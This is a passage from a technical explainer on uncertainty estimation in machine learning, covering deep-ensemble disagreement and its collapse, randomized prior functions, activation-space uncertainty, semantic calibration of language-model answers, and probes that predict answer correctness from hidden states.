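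When the networks marked roads in aerial photographs, this variance had a correlation of 0.80 with the error, about the same as for dropout and an ensemble of five networks. On microscope images of neural tissue, the correlation was 0.43, against 0.37 for dropout and 0.38 for the ensemble. The variance distinguished familiar photographs from images of house numbers with an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.84 for dropout and 0.92 for the ensemble. But its AUROC was only 0.57, close to chance, when the unfamiliar images were aerial photographs from another road dataset, and the ensemble did no better.

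These results do not directly test the mean-only rule, because the loss applies to individual random runs. Under squared error, the average loss over these runs includes the output variance, and cross-entropy penalises spread in a similar way. Training therefore pushes the spread down in general, but may reduce it less on difficult images. This could explain why the remaining spread tracks errors, but it gives no reason to expect the spread to match the errors in size.

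## Disagreement among separately trained networks

In moment networks, the spread comes from noise that the experimenter injects, but spread can also come from training. If researchers train a network twice on the same data from different random starting weights, the two versions usually give similar answers for familiar inputs but may differ on unfamiliar ones. A *deep ensemble* is a set of networks trained this way, and many researchers interpret the *disagreement* among its members as epistemic uncertainty.

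### Measuring disagreement

In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016), Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell recommend training about five networks of the same design and averaging their predictions. Each network has its own random starting weights and order of examples, but all of them train on the full data set. The researchers got worse results with an older technique that trains each network on a random sample drawn with replacement, which contains only about 63% of the distinct examples.

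For M classifiers with predictions p₁ to p_M, and with H standing for entropy,

disagreement = H(average of p₁, …, p_M) − average of H(p₁), …, H(p_M)

This is the mutual-information formula for epistemic uncertainty, with the trained networks as the candidate models. Suppose one network gives heads a probability of 90% and another gives it 50%. Their average prediction of 70% has an entropy of 0.61 *nats*, the unit of entropy when using natural logarithms, while the entropies of the two separate predictions average 0.51 nats. The disagreement is the difference, 0.10 nats. It would be zero if both networks gave 70%.

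For numerical targets, researchers usually measure disagreement by the variance of the networks' outputs. Under squared error, each network approximates the conditional mean, so this variance leaves out the noise in the targets. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues fitted five such networks to 20 noisy points from a cubic curve and found that the variance of their outputs was a poorer guide to uncertainty than a variance learned through the loss. They therefore recommend networks that output both a mean and a variance.

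Disagreement is a property of the set of networks. If one network gives 90% and another gives 50%, neither receives the other's output, and neither has to represent the difference internally. A probe on a single network could therefore fail to detect it. Disagreement results from running the training procedure several times, and it does not show that any one network represents its own ignorance.

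### The empirical record

Ensembles have often performed well. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand categories, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues reduced the error rate from 22.2% with one network to 19.1% with five and 18.7% with ten. The average cross-entropy fell from 0.96 to 0.81 and then 0.79. They also gave images of letters to networks trained on handwritten digits. The entropy of the average prediction rose as they added networks, as it should for images that belong to none of the classes the networks learned.

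*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) compared ensembles with several other methods on photographs with 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths. Calibration worsened for every method as the distortion grew, but ensembles had the lowest calibration error at the higher strengths. Doubling the number of filters in a single network did not give the same benefit, so the ensembles' advantage was not simply due to size. Most of that advantage came from the first five members. On rotated and shifted digits, however, a method that learns a distribution over the weights did better than ensembles.

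Most of this evidence concerns the average prediction. Averaging improves accuracy and reduces overconfidence even if nobody measures the disagreement. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) tested disagreement itself, using five networks that predict the consequences of an agent's actions. When the actions came from a policy for the task, disagreement had a correlation of 0.678 with the prediction error. When the actions were random, which took the networks further from their training data, the correlation was 0.027, so disagreement gave almost no indication of error in the unfamiliar situations where a warning would be most useful.

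### When an ensemble samples from a posterior

The theoretical case for ensembles is that their members might resemble samples from a Bayesian *posterior*, the distribution over possible models given the data. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, prove that this can hold exactly for linear models with normal noise and a normal prior. Each member needs its own noisy copy of the targets and its own *anchor*, a set of weights drawn at random from the prior. Training then minimises

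sum of (noisy target − prediction)² + (noise variance / prior variance) × (distance from the anchor)²

Suppose the task is to estimate a single number. The prior has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and there is one reading of 2 with a noise variance of 1. The posterior then has a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.5. Each ensemble member has its own target, drawn from a distribution with mean 2, and its own anchor, drawn from a distribution with mean 0. Both distributions have a variance of 1, and the member's best fit is the midpoint between its target and its anchor. Across the ensemble, these midpoints have a mean of 1 and a variance of (1 + 1)/4 = 0.5, the same as the posterior. If every member instead used the original reading and an anchor of 0, they would all give 1, with no spread.

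For neural networks, Osband and colleagues give each ensemble member a second network with random weights that never change. Training adjusts only the first network to make the sum of the two fit the data. The sums agree where there are data, but can differ elsewhere because the fixed networks differ. In reinforcement learning, where an agent must explore to find rewards, these ensembles significantly outperformed ensembles without the fixed networks. With neural networks, the method no longer guarantees exact posterior samples. Even in the linear case, the posterior depends on the noise level and prior that the experimenter chooses, as well as on the targets.

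Ordinary deep ensembles have neither anchors nor noisy targets, but Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, offer another reason why they might work. They estimate epistemic uncertainty by retraining on randomly reweighted versions of the data, and prove that the estimate approaches the Bayesian mutual information as the amount of data grows. They then split the estimate into a part due to the data and a part due to random initial weights and example order. In their experiments, the second part, which a deep ensemble captures, was usually larger.

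The proof assumes that different parameters give different predictions and that training finds the single best fit. If both were true, random starts would make no difference. The first assumption fails for large networks, because many sets of weights can implement the same function. *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (2026) analyses this redundancy as a source of uncertainty that prediction-based measures miss. The experiments therefore support ordinary ensembles more directly than the proof does.

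### Training that removes the disagreement

Young argues that disagreement reflects the training procedure rather than epistemic uncertainty. The argument uses a noisy version of the example with two inputs. All the data come from input 0 and reveal nothing about a hidden bit. At input 1, the label is 1 with probability 0.9 if the bit is 1, and with probability 0.1 if the bit is 0. When the bit is unknown, the right probability for label 1 is 50%, which gives an entropy of 0.693 nats. Knowing the bit would reduce the entropy to 0.325 nats, all of it from noise. The difference, 0.368 nats, is the epistemic part.

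If an ensemble measured the epistemic uncertainty correctly, half its members would predict 0.1 and half would predict 0.9. Young's Theorem 5 shows why good training prevents this. The networks train on many versions of a problem, each with its own hidden bit, and learn to predict the label at input 1 from a data set. The bit is 1 in half of the versions, so a prediction of 0.5 minimizes cross-entropy. With enough training, every member approaches this prediction and the disagreement falls to zero, however many members there are. The epistemic uncertainty is still 0.368 nats, because it depends on the problem and not on the networks.

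Young confirmed this with ensembles of eight small networks. Their disagreement fell from 0.231 nats early in training to 0.00035 nats after 3,000 times as much training. Even the early disagreement came from the random starting weights, whose effect training had not yet removed, rather than from the hidden bit.

A calibration check would miss this failure because half the labels are 1 among the cases where the ensemble predicts 50%. The check compares only the overall prediction with outcomes, while the error is in how the ensemble divides the uncertainty between noise and ignorance. Recalibration can't help either, since 50% needs no correction. The error still matters for decisions, because someone who took the lack of disagreement as a sign of pure chance would see no reason to collect labels at input 1, although a few labels would probably reveal the bit.

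The theorem concerns the spread across networks, so it doesn't rule out other ways to detect the ignorance. One is the paired-answer method of Johnson and colleagues, which trains a network to predict a second label after seeing the first. If the first label at input 1 is 1, the correct probability that the second is also 1 is 0.82. Their formula gives a variance of 0.5 × (0.82 − 0.5) = 0.16, which is correct for a probability that is either 0.1 or 0.9. A single network could produce this figure if its training data included pairs of labels.

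### Spread that depends on the starting weights

Young's Theorem 6 covers the opposite situation, in which many different solutions fit the training data perfectly. Consider a linear model that predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and suppose that the only training example has input (1, 0) and target y. For this input and for a new input, or *query*, of (0.6, 0.8), the predictions are

training input: w₁  
query: 0.6w₁ + 0.8w₂

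Gradient descent on squared error moves w₁ to y. It never changes w₂, which has no effect on the training error. Every trained model therefore predicts 0.6y + 0.8w₂ for the query, with w₂ still at its random starting value. If the starting weights have a standard deviation of α, then

ensemble variance = 0.8² × α² = 0.64α²

On the same data, the predictions have a standard deviation of 0.8 with α = 1 and 0.08 with α = 0.1. The correct standard deviation depends on how large w₂ might plausibly be. If the prior gives each weight a variance of τ², the correct variance is 0.64τ², and the ensemble's variance is wrong by a factor of (α/τ)² unless α equals τ. In simulations with 60 weights, 20 examples and 256 ensemble members, the median difference from the general formula was 1.9%.

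This complements the result of Osband and colleagues. The starting weights act as anchors, and the spread is right only if they come from the right prior. Even when the size of the spread is wrong, the ensemble in this model still ranks queries correctly by uncertainty, because the factor (α/τ)² is the same for every query. The spread is zero at the training input (1, 0) and the full α² at (0, 1), about which the data contain no information.

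Both theorems describe idealised limits. Theorem 5 assumes unlimited training and a single best predictor, while Theorem 6 assumes a linear model that fits noiseless data exactly. An ordinary ensemble trains for a limited time on one finite data set, and Young places it between the two cases. Experiments are therefore needed to measure how often disagreement fails in practice.

### Collapse in ordinary ensembles

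In *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024), Fellaji, Pennerath and colleagues trained ensembles of ten networks on three image data sets, one of them of digits, using between 0.5% and 100% of the training data. Each network had two hidden layers, with 128 and 64 units in the smallest networks and 2,048 and 1,024 in the largest. The researchers expected disagreement to fall with more data and to rise with network size, because a larger network can fit the same data in more ways. On the digits, disagreement fell with every increase in data but never rose with network size. On the other two data sets, it rose with network size in only 15% and 17% of comparisons.

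They then added a term to the loss that made each member slightly favour a different class, equivalent to adding one false example for every 20 real ones. This made disagreement rise with network size in at least 96% of comparisons. It also made disagreement much larger, but not consistently more useful:

| Data set | Ensemble | Average disagreement (nats) | AUROC for errors | AUROC for unfamiliar images |
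|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Ordinary | 0.014 | 0.934 | 0.883 |
| | Conflicting | 0.245 | 0.932 | 0.862 |
| House numbers | Ordinary | 0.079 | 0.826 | 0.772 |
| | Conflicting | 0.427 | 0.782 | 0.782 |
| Small photographs | Ordinary | 0.102 | 0.748 | 0.691 |
| | Conflicting | 0.507 | 0.741 | 0.742 |

On the digits, the ordinary ensemble's disagreement was tiny but still separated right answers from wrong ones very well. Disagreement becoming too small is therefore a separate problem from disagreement failing to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

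Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, suggests that wide networks disagree less because each one already averages over many internal parts, as an ensemble does. The analogy comes from experiments with ensembles whose members are themselves ensembles. Kirsch divided 24 trained classifiers of small photographs into groups, ranging from 24 groups of one to two groups of 12, and averaged the predictions within each group. As the groups grew, they disagreed less about unfamiliar pictures of house numbers, and the AUROC for detecting these pictures slowly fell. In a regression task with four training points, disagreement among ten groups also shrank as the group size increased from one network to 64.

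The disagreement between groups must shrink when the groups are large enough, because averages of many independent networks approach the same value. But regrouping destroys no information. The total disagreement among the 24 networks is the disagreement between groups plus the disagreement within them, and more of that total is within groups when the groups are larger.

A single wide network may hide disagreement in the same way, but this is less certain. Kirsch found that disagreement within ensembles of ten digit classifiers fell as the networks became wider, while accuracy hardly changed. But the AUROC for telling clothing from digits rose slightly. In theory, infinitely wide networks all converge to the same function under certain conditions, which would also explain the falling disagreement. Kirsch accepts that the experiments do not establish the cause.

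The collapse is partly due to the arithmetic of small ensembles. In *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026) show that a small ensemble cannot produce every combination of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Suppose five networks classify a picture as a dog or a wolf, and their average probability for "wolf" is 2%. They disagree most if four networks give 0% and the fifth gives 10%. Even then, the aleatoric uncertainty is 0.065 nats and the epistemic uncertainty only 0.033. With 50 networks, the average would also be 2% if one were certain of "wolf" and the other 49 were certain of "dog", and all of the uncertainty would then be epistemic.

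Larger networks tend to make more confident predictions, so more of their cases fall in this restricted range. When Christensen and colleagues increased network size from 4 million to 41 million parameters, the epistemic share of total uncertainty fell to about 20%, while accuracy and the detection of unfamiliar classes improved. Adding ensemble members raised the epistemic share, as expected from the arithmetic, but the researchers do not think this limit is the only cause of collapse.

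### Graph networks

The evidence against ordinary ensembles is stronger for graph neural networks, which process linked data such as molecules and road maps. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy, 2026) tested ensembles of five networks on eight data sets. In classification, the ensembles gave correct labels less than 1% more likelihood than a single network did, compared with about 20% more on well-known image benchmarks. In regression, the gain was typically about 5% and at most 14%. Ensembles of ten showed the same pattern.

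The worst result came from estimating traffic speeds on a road network. A single network had an average negative log-likelihood of 2.51 (lower is better), and the ensemble had 2.39. Predicting the same normal distribution for every road scored 1.37. A Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the observed roads, scored 0.98. The ensemble's uncertainty was low almost everywhere and sometimes peaked at roads whose speeds were in the training data.

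Vieira and colleagues also tested where the small gains came from by combining the ensemble's average prediction with the variance from one randomly chosen member, which removed the contribution of disagreement. On two of three regression data sets, this did almost as well as the full ensemble, so most of the gain came from a more accurate average. The members had learned nearly the same function with different weights, since averaging their weights into one network generally gave worse results than using a single member.

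Separately trained networks that pass information between linked items probably agree because this makes their predictions for neighbouring items similar. If all members of an ensemble fit the training items and their predictions change little from one neighbour to the next, they cannot differ much on the items in between. Vieira and colleagues use this to derive an upper bound on the variance across members. A network that ignores the links can vary between training items, so the bound does not explain why wide image classifiers agree.

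### Uncertainty from one frozen network

An ensemble of five networks takes five times as much computation to train and run as a single network, so several researchers have tried to obtain a similar signal from one trained network. Kirsch extracted ten smaller networks from a single wide digit classifier by learning which weights to keep in each. They disagreed nearly as much as ten separately trained networks did. However, the procedure rewarded differences between the ten selections, so it may have created some of this disagreement. The entropy of their average prediction was also worse for detecting unfamiliar images than the entropy of the original network's prediction.

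*Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks* leaves the network intact and measures how far a new input's activations are from those of the training data. Its authors, Bergna, Depeweg and colleagues, first run the training inputs through the frozen network and store the values that enter the activation functions at chosen layers. They compress these into a smaller set of reference points. For a new input, each unit keeps its usual output but also receives a variance from a Gaussian process. With a single reference point at distance d, and ignoring a small numerical correction, the variance is

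c² × (1 − exp(−d²/ℓ²))

The variance is zero at the reference point, 63% of its maximum c² at a distance of ℓ, and 98% at twice that distance. The method computes c and ℓ from simple statistics of the stored activations, then passes the variances through the remaining layers, much as a moment network does.

Its scores for unfamiliar images were at least as good as an ensemble's. For a network trained on digits, the simpler version separated digits from clothing with an AUROC of 0.976, compared with 0.962 for the ensemble. For a network trained on clothing, the simpler version's AUROC was 0.993 and the ensemble's was 0.938. The digit classifier's probabilities did not improve. Their average cross-entropy was 0.073, compared with 0.068 for the unmodified network.

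The method adds to the trained network a record of its training activations and a rule that turns distance from them into variance. The activation functions themselves are known. A ReLU gives 0 for an input of −3 whether or not any training example produced that input. The variance expresses an assumption that the network is less reliable far from its training activations. Training arranges the activation space, which determines which inputs count as close. The record contains no labels, so the variance at a reference point is the same whether the labels there were consistent or contradictory.

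Bergna and colleagues stored about 12 million activations per chosen layer from LLaMA-3.2-3B, a language model with about three billion parameters, as it processed Wikipedia articles. The resulting uncertainty distinguished new Wikipedia passages from general web text. With roughly a thousand or more reference points, it did so better than any uniform rescaling of the model's output scores could. The researchers note that LLaMA's original training had probably included such web text. High uncertainty meant that a passage was unlike the articles in the record, so adding web text to the record could have lowered the uncertainty for the same passage.

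## Calibration of answers from pretrained language models

A language model can express some uncertainty without an ensemble of several networks or a distance measure that relies on recorded training activations, because it outputs a probability for every possible next token. In a *base model*, which is trained only to predict text, these probabilities usually match how often each token comes next. Base models' answers are often calibrated too, even though nothing in that training checks whether a complete answer is true.

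### Why next-token probabilities tend to be calibrated

Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, tested 23 base models on web pages from August 2026, which they selected to limit overlap with the training data. They compared the probability of each model's top choice for the next token with how often that choice was right. The average gap was between 0.4 and 1.6 percentage points in models with 14 million to 72 billion parameters. They also tried to improve the predictions of 45 models with corrections that used only the predicted probabilities. No correction lowered the loss on new text by more than 0.34%, but better corrections may exist, so this result does not set an upper limit on the calibration error.

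The theory of proper scoring rules guarantees calibration for a network that has found the true probabilities. No language model has, so the theory does not fully explain the calibration of pretrained models. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) proves that a weaker condition is enough. Under a strictly proper loss, yes-or-no predictions are perfectly calibrated exactly when adjusting them based only on their own values cannot lower the expected loss.

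Suppose a model gives its top token a probability of 70% in many contexts, but the token appears in only 60% of them. If the only question is whether that token comes next, the average cross-entropy is

at 70%: −0.6 log 0.7 − 0.4 log 0.3 = 0.696  
at 60%: −0.6 log 0.6 − 0.4 log 0.4 = 0.673

Replacing 70% with 60% wherever it occurs would lower the loss by 0.023, even if the network understood the text no better. A deep network could represent this adjustment with a few extra layers, so Błasiok and colleagues suggest that a well-trained network has already made it.

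The argument does not apply to a model that cannot represent the correction. In one of their examples, one class is spread evenly between −3 and 1 and the other between −1 and 3. The correct probability of the second class is 0 below −1, 0.5 between −1 and 1, and 1 above that. Logistic regression can only fit a smooth S-shaped curve to these steps, and the best such curve is badly calibrated.

The loss also has to be low on new data. Older image classifiers fitted small data sets so closely that their loss was much higher on new data than on the training examples, and many became overconfident. Many language models see their training text only once, so their loss on new text stays close to their training loss.

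A calibrated model's predictions may still carry very little information. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues give the example of a model that ignores the context and gives each token a probability equal to its overall frequency in the language. If 5% of all tokens are "the", it gives "the" a probability of 5% everywhere and is perfectly calibrated.

### From tokens to whole answers

A language model can be calibrated on individual tokens but not on whole answers. Suppose every answer has five tokens, and a model always gives its preferred token a probability of 80%. The preferred token is always right on half the questions. On the other half, it is right 60% of the time, independently at each position. The preferred tokens are therefore right 80% of the time, so the model is calibrated token by token. It gives its whole preferred answer a probability of 0.8⁵, or 33%, but that answer is right 54%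 of the time.

Errors can also build up as a model writes. In training, it continues text from the training data, but when it generates an answer, its input also includes the tokens it has already produced. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, compared the entropy of base models' predictions during generation with their loss on human text. The two should be equal if the models are calibrated over whole texts. Instead, the entropy rose further above the loss as the generated text grew longer, up to the limit of 1,024 tokens, so short answers leave less room for errors to build up. A tenfold increase in model size reduced the discrepancy by only about 11% on encyclopedia articles and stories, but by roughly half on code.

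Another difficulty is that the same answer can be worded in many ways. Multiple-choice questions avoid this because, unlike open-ended questions, they list the options, so a single letter can stand for a whole answer. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) reports that large models' probabilities for lettered options were well calibrated, although the format of the question mattered.

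### Semantic confidence from 50 samples

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, deal with wording by asking each question 50 times and grouping the answers by meaning. Suppose a model gives these answers when asked for the capital of Australia:

| Meaning | Wordings | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra | "Canberra" (18), "It's Canberra" (10), "The capital is Canberra" (7) | 35 |
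| Sydney | "Sydney" (8), "It's Sydney" (4) | 12 |
| Melbourne | "Melbourne" (3) | 3 |

The semantic confidence is 35/50, or 70%, although the most common wording accounts for only 36% of the samples. The model is semantically calibrated if its most common answer is right for 70% of the questions on which its semantic confidence is 70%.

This 70% applies to the most common answer, not to a randomly chosen sample. If the most common answer is right on 70% of such questions, a randomly chosen sample is right 49% to 58% of the time. The estimate is also noisy, with a standard error of 6.5 percentage points for 50 samples and a true share of 70%.

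The researchers usually extracted final answers to mathematics questions with simple text matching. For trivia, they used another language model to shorten each answer and group answers that meant the same thing. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) warns that this grouping can introduce errors. For example, if the second model treated "Seattle" and "Seattle, WA" as different answers, the measured confidence would be too low.

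### The reweighting argument

Nakkiran and colleagues explain semantic calibration by extending the argument about single predictions to whole answers. They define calibration relative to a *grouping*, which is any rule that sorts the possible answers to a question into a finite number of groups, for example by meaning, first letter or language. A model is calibrated relative to a grouping if its confidence in the most probable group matches how often the reference answer belongs to that group. A model can be calibrated relative to one grouping but not another.

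Suppose a model's most common answer is right on only 60% of the questions where its confidence is 70%. The model could multiply the probability of every wording of that answer by 0.643 and then rescale all the probabilities to add up to 1. In the Australian example, the multiplication would reduce "Canberra" from 0.70 to 0.45 and leave the other answers at a total of 0.30, and rescaling would bring these to 0.60 and 0.40. The wordings within each group would keep their relative probabilities. Making this change on every question with 70% confidence would lower the average loss per answer by 0.023, the same gain as in the single-token case.

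Their Theorem 7 states that a model is perfectly calibrated relative to a grouping if and only if no reweighting of this kind can lower its loss, where the multiplier may depend on the confidence but on nothing else about the question. They call this condition *local loss optimality*. It is a weak condition because the model only has to do at least as well as these reweighted versions of itself, and it can still be far from the best possible model. They prove the theorem and an approximate version for nearly calibrated models.

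The pressure towards calibration weakens quickly as the error shrinks. If answers given 70% confidence were right 69% of the time, correcting the confidence would lower the loss by only about 0.0002 per answer, roughly a hundredth of the reduction in the 60% case. The argument is therefore stronger against large calibration errors than against small ones.

Nakkiran and colleagues conjecture that pretraining reaches local loss optimality, meaning that it removes any error the model could easily learn to correct. Their calibration theorem does not show this. As partial support, they cite a separate theorem about networks slightly larger than those needed to make a correction. If training finds the lowest loss available to these networks, that correction can no longer improve them much. Real pretraining may not find the lowest loss, so the conjecture remains unproved for language models.

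It also matters which corrections are easy to learn. A language model has no dial for the total probability of "Canberra". It can only adjust one token at a time, starting with the first. In the example, the reweighted model has to set

new probability of a token ∝ old probability × (1 − 0.357 g)

where g is the probability that the answer will end up meaning "Canberra" if that token comes next. The token "Canberra" has g = 1, so its multiplier is 0.643. "Sydney" has g = 0 and a multiplier of 1. An opening such as "The" commits the model to neither city. If g is 0.7 after "The", the multiplier is 0.75, and most of the correction happens later, when the model names a city.

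The number 0.357 applies only to questions with 70% confidence, so the model needs its overall confidence before it writes the first token. It then needs g for each possible next token. In this sense, the model must represent its own distribution over answers, though it does not need to identify the correct one.

Theorem 10 proves that a small circuit could calculate the new token probabilities from the old ones and these confidences. The claim that training would easily find such a circuit is a conjecture.

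Together, the three steps predict that a base model will be semantically calibrated when it can estimate the distribution of its answers from the question alone. The theory gives no reason to expect calibration in other cases, such as models fine-tuned on preferences or rewards, but does not rule it out.

### Tests on base models

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They used up to 10,000 questions from each of four sets: two of mathematics problems, GSM8K (school level) and OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition level), and two of factual questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. Each prompt included five worked examples that showed the model whether to answer in a word or phrase, in a full sentence, or, for mathematics only, with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers sampled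 answers from the models' unmodified probabilities.

Nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, whether their answer was a phrase or a sentence. On OpenMathInstruct-2, for example, the Qwen3 base models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters had calibration errors between 0.017 and 0.031 for direct answers. The agreement between the two styles supports the theory, because writing a sentence adds many possible wordings but should hardly affect what the model can predict about its answer.

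Model size had little effect on calibration. Even models with under a billion parameters were well calibrated, and calibration error had no visible relation to accuracy. Small models get more questions wrong, but their samples also agree less often, so their confidence is lower too. Earlier studies of multiple-choice questions had found that calibration improved with size, so this result may be specific to semantic confidence.

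Calibrated confidence helps to pick out errors only if it varies between questions. When it does, answers with higher confidence are right more often, so confidence separates right answers from wrong ones to some extent.

### Weak pluralities in step-by-step answers

Base models were much less well calibrated when they reasoned step by step on mathematics. For the same three Qwen3 models on OpenMathInstruct-2, calibration error rose to between 0.20 and 0.23, and the models were underconfident.

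Taking the most common of many sampled answers can make a model underconfident. Suppose a model solves the same problem 50 times, getting the right answer, 72, in 30 attempts and various wrong numbers in the other 20. The most common answer is right, but the confidence, which is the share of attempts that gave that answer, is only 60%. If this happens on most problems, accuracy is close to 100% while confidence stays near 60%. Nakkiran and colleagues found this pattern on GSM8K, where the most common answer was almost always right but often had only a weak plurality.

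The 60% is still a correct estimate of the chance that a single attempt at this problem reaches 72. The model is underconfident only about the result of the vote.

Reweighting towards the most common answer would lower the loss here too, so the theory has to explain why training doesn't produce this reweighting. The model usually can't predict its final answer before doing the reasoning. The opening words of a solution give little indication of the final number, so g is about the same for every candidate token, and multiplying all their probabilities by the same factor changes nothing after rescaling. To shift the final answer, the model would have to detect the later tokens at which a solution goes wrong.

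Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, found better calibration in long answers. They tested fine-tuned and reasoning models on seven sets of science and mathematics questions, sampling ten answers to each prompt. The share of those answers that agreed was a well-calibrated measure of confidence, even on problems that needed many steps.

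The two results are hard to compare directly. Müller and colleagues left base models out of this experiment because those models handled long answers poorly. On multiple-choice questions, their models judged each option separately as correct or incorrect, so wrong answers could not scatter over many values as they do in open-ended arithmetic. Part of their evidence is the correlation between confidence and accuracy, which would be perfect even if accuracy were always 20 points higher than confidence. Their results still show that agreement can remain informative after long reasoning, and they fit the theory, which allows calibration to arise in some other way.

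### Can a model learn to predict its own answers?

Nakkiran and colleagues tested the proposed mechanism more directly with *adapters*, small sets of extra weights that adjust an existing model. They used five Qwen2.5 base models, from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, with each of the three response styles on GSM8K, making 15 combinations.

For each combination, they sampled 50 answers per question from the original model and kept only the final answers. They then trained an adapter to produce these final answers immediately after reading the question. In the step-by-step case, the adapter had to predict the original model's final answer without generating the reasoning first. The targets were the model's own answers, right or wrong, so training didn't require the correct answers.

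On 2,000 held-out questions, they measured how far the adapter fell short:

gap = adapter's loss on the original model's answers − entropy of those answers

The original model's answers vary from sample to sample, so no predictor can achieve a loss lower than their entropy. If the original model splits its answers evenly between 72 and 80, the entropy is 0.69. An adapter that gives each number 50% has a loss of 0.69 and a gap of zero. An adapter that gives one number 90% and the other 10% has a loss of 1.20 and a gap of 0.51.

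Combinations with a small gap also had a small calibration error, as the theory predicts. The gap and the error were both large for the step-by-step answers and for the smallest model when it answered in sentences.

The experiment used one model family and one set of problems, and most of the combinations with large gaps involved step-by-step reasoning. Such reasoning could affect calibration for other reasons, which may explain much of the correlation. The smallest model's sentences are stronger evidence because the prediction held there without any step-by-step reasoning.

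The objection to flexible probes also applies to the adapter. The adapter changes the model's computation, so its success shows that the model can easily learn to predict its own answers, but not that the model was already predicting them.

### Limits of calibration as evidence

Calibration is an average over a set of questions. Suppose a model has 70% confidence in each of its answers to 100 questions, half about capitals and half about dates. If it gets 90% of the capitals and 50% of the dates right, it is perfectly calibrated on the whole set, but its confidence is 20 points too low for capitals and 20 points too high for dates.

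A model that could tell the two kinds of question apart could remove this error. Nakkiran and colleagues extend their theory in this way to explain how one model can be calibrated on several question sets at once. The four sets in their tests are easy to distinguish. The same reasoning doesn't guarantee calibration on a group that the model can't recognise, such as the questions on which it is confidently wrong.

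The theory strictly applies only to questions from the model's training distribution, and pretraining rewards a model for matching its training text, whether or not that text is true. If most people who write about a topic make the same mistake, a good text predictor will repeat it with high confidence. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore expect that models could be miscalibrated on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, though they did not test this.

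Repeated sampling cannot reveal an error that every sample shares. Müller and colleagues list this as one way agreement can mislead, along with ambiguous questions. If a question has two reasonable interpretations, a model may split its answers evenly even though it can answer each one correctly, and semantic confidence does not distinguish this split from one caused by ignorance.

Finally, semantic calibration is only indirect evidence that the network represents uncertainty internally. The 70% confidence is calculated from 50 separate runs, much as disagreement is calculated across several networks, so no single run has to contain that number. According to the theory, a model with easy access to its own confidence will become calibrated, but a model could also become calibrated without such access.

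A more direct test would be to look for the confidence in the hidden state just before the first token of the answer, and then change it. If the model uses it, raising the confidence should make "Canberra" more common in the next 50 samples. Nakkiran and colleagues did not try this.

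## Reading confidence from the hidden states of language models

Measuring semantic confidence takes dozens of sampled answers per question. If a model's hidden states already contain that confidence, a probe could read it in a single run of the model. Several groups have trained probes to predict whether a model's answers are right, often with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95. But a high AUROC doesn't show that a probe is reading confidence, because it could also predict errors by detecting hard questions, unfamiliar topics or badly formed answers, where errors are more common.

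### How a correctness probe works

To build a correctness probe, researchers ask a model thousands of questions with known answers and label each of its answers right or wrong. For each answer they save the hidden state h at one layer and one token. They then fit a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the activations into a probability:

probability of a right answer = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

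Training adjusts only the weights w and the constant b. A weighted sum of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a sum of 2 gives 88%. The researchers then measure the AUROC on questions they didn't use for training.

The choice of token matters. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, tested four models with seven or eight billion parameters on ten datasets. If a model writes a long sentence about the capital of Connecticut, only the word "Hartford" decides whether the answer is right. Probes on such *exact answer tokens* worked best. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, the AUROCs were:

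| Confidence score | Trivia | Pronouns | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest output score among the answer tokens | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Probe at the last token of the response | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Probe at the exact answer token | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The advantage over output scores was smaller for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, at 0.83 against 0.79 on trivia and 0.95 against 0.89 on mathematics.

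Probes at the end of the question, before the model had written anything, predicted fairly well whether it would answer correctly. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) found that such probes also work in models with up to 70 billion parameters, and that they predict success better than the models' stated confidence. But a probe at this point can't distinguish a correct answer from a wrong answer to the same question, because its reading is the same in both cases.

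In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Anthropic researchers had earlier trained models to predict whether they would answer a question correctly. They added an output for the probability that the model knows the answer, and trained it on the share of 30 sampled answers that were right. A model with 52 billion parameters reached an AUROC of 0.864 on trivia. However, they fine-tuned the whole model, so the ability to make this prediction may have come from the training, as with Nakkiran and colleagues' adapters.

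The trained output also responded sensibly to new information. For a question about which state founded a rodeo hall of fame in 2013, the score was 18%, but it rose to 78% when the prompt included an encyclopedia article with the answer. In mathematics problems, correct hints raised the score more than incorrect ones, and hints copied from other problems lowered it. The score therefore did not simply rise with prompt length.

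### Probing for the spread of answers

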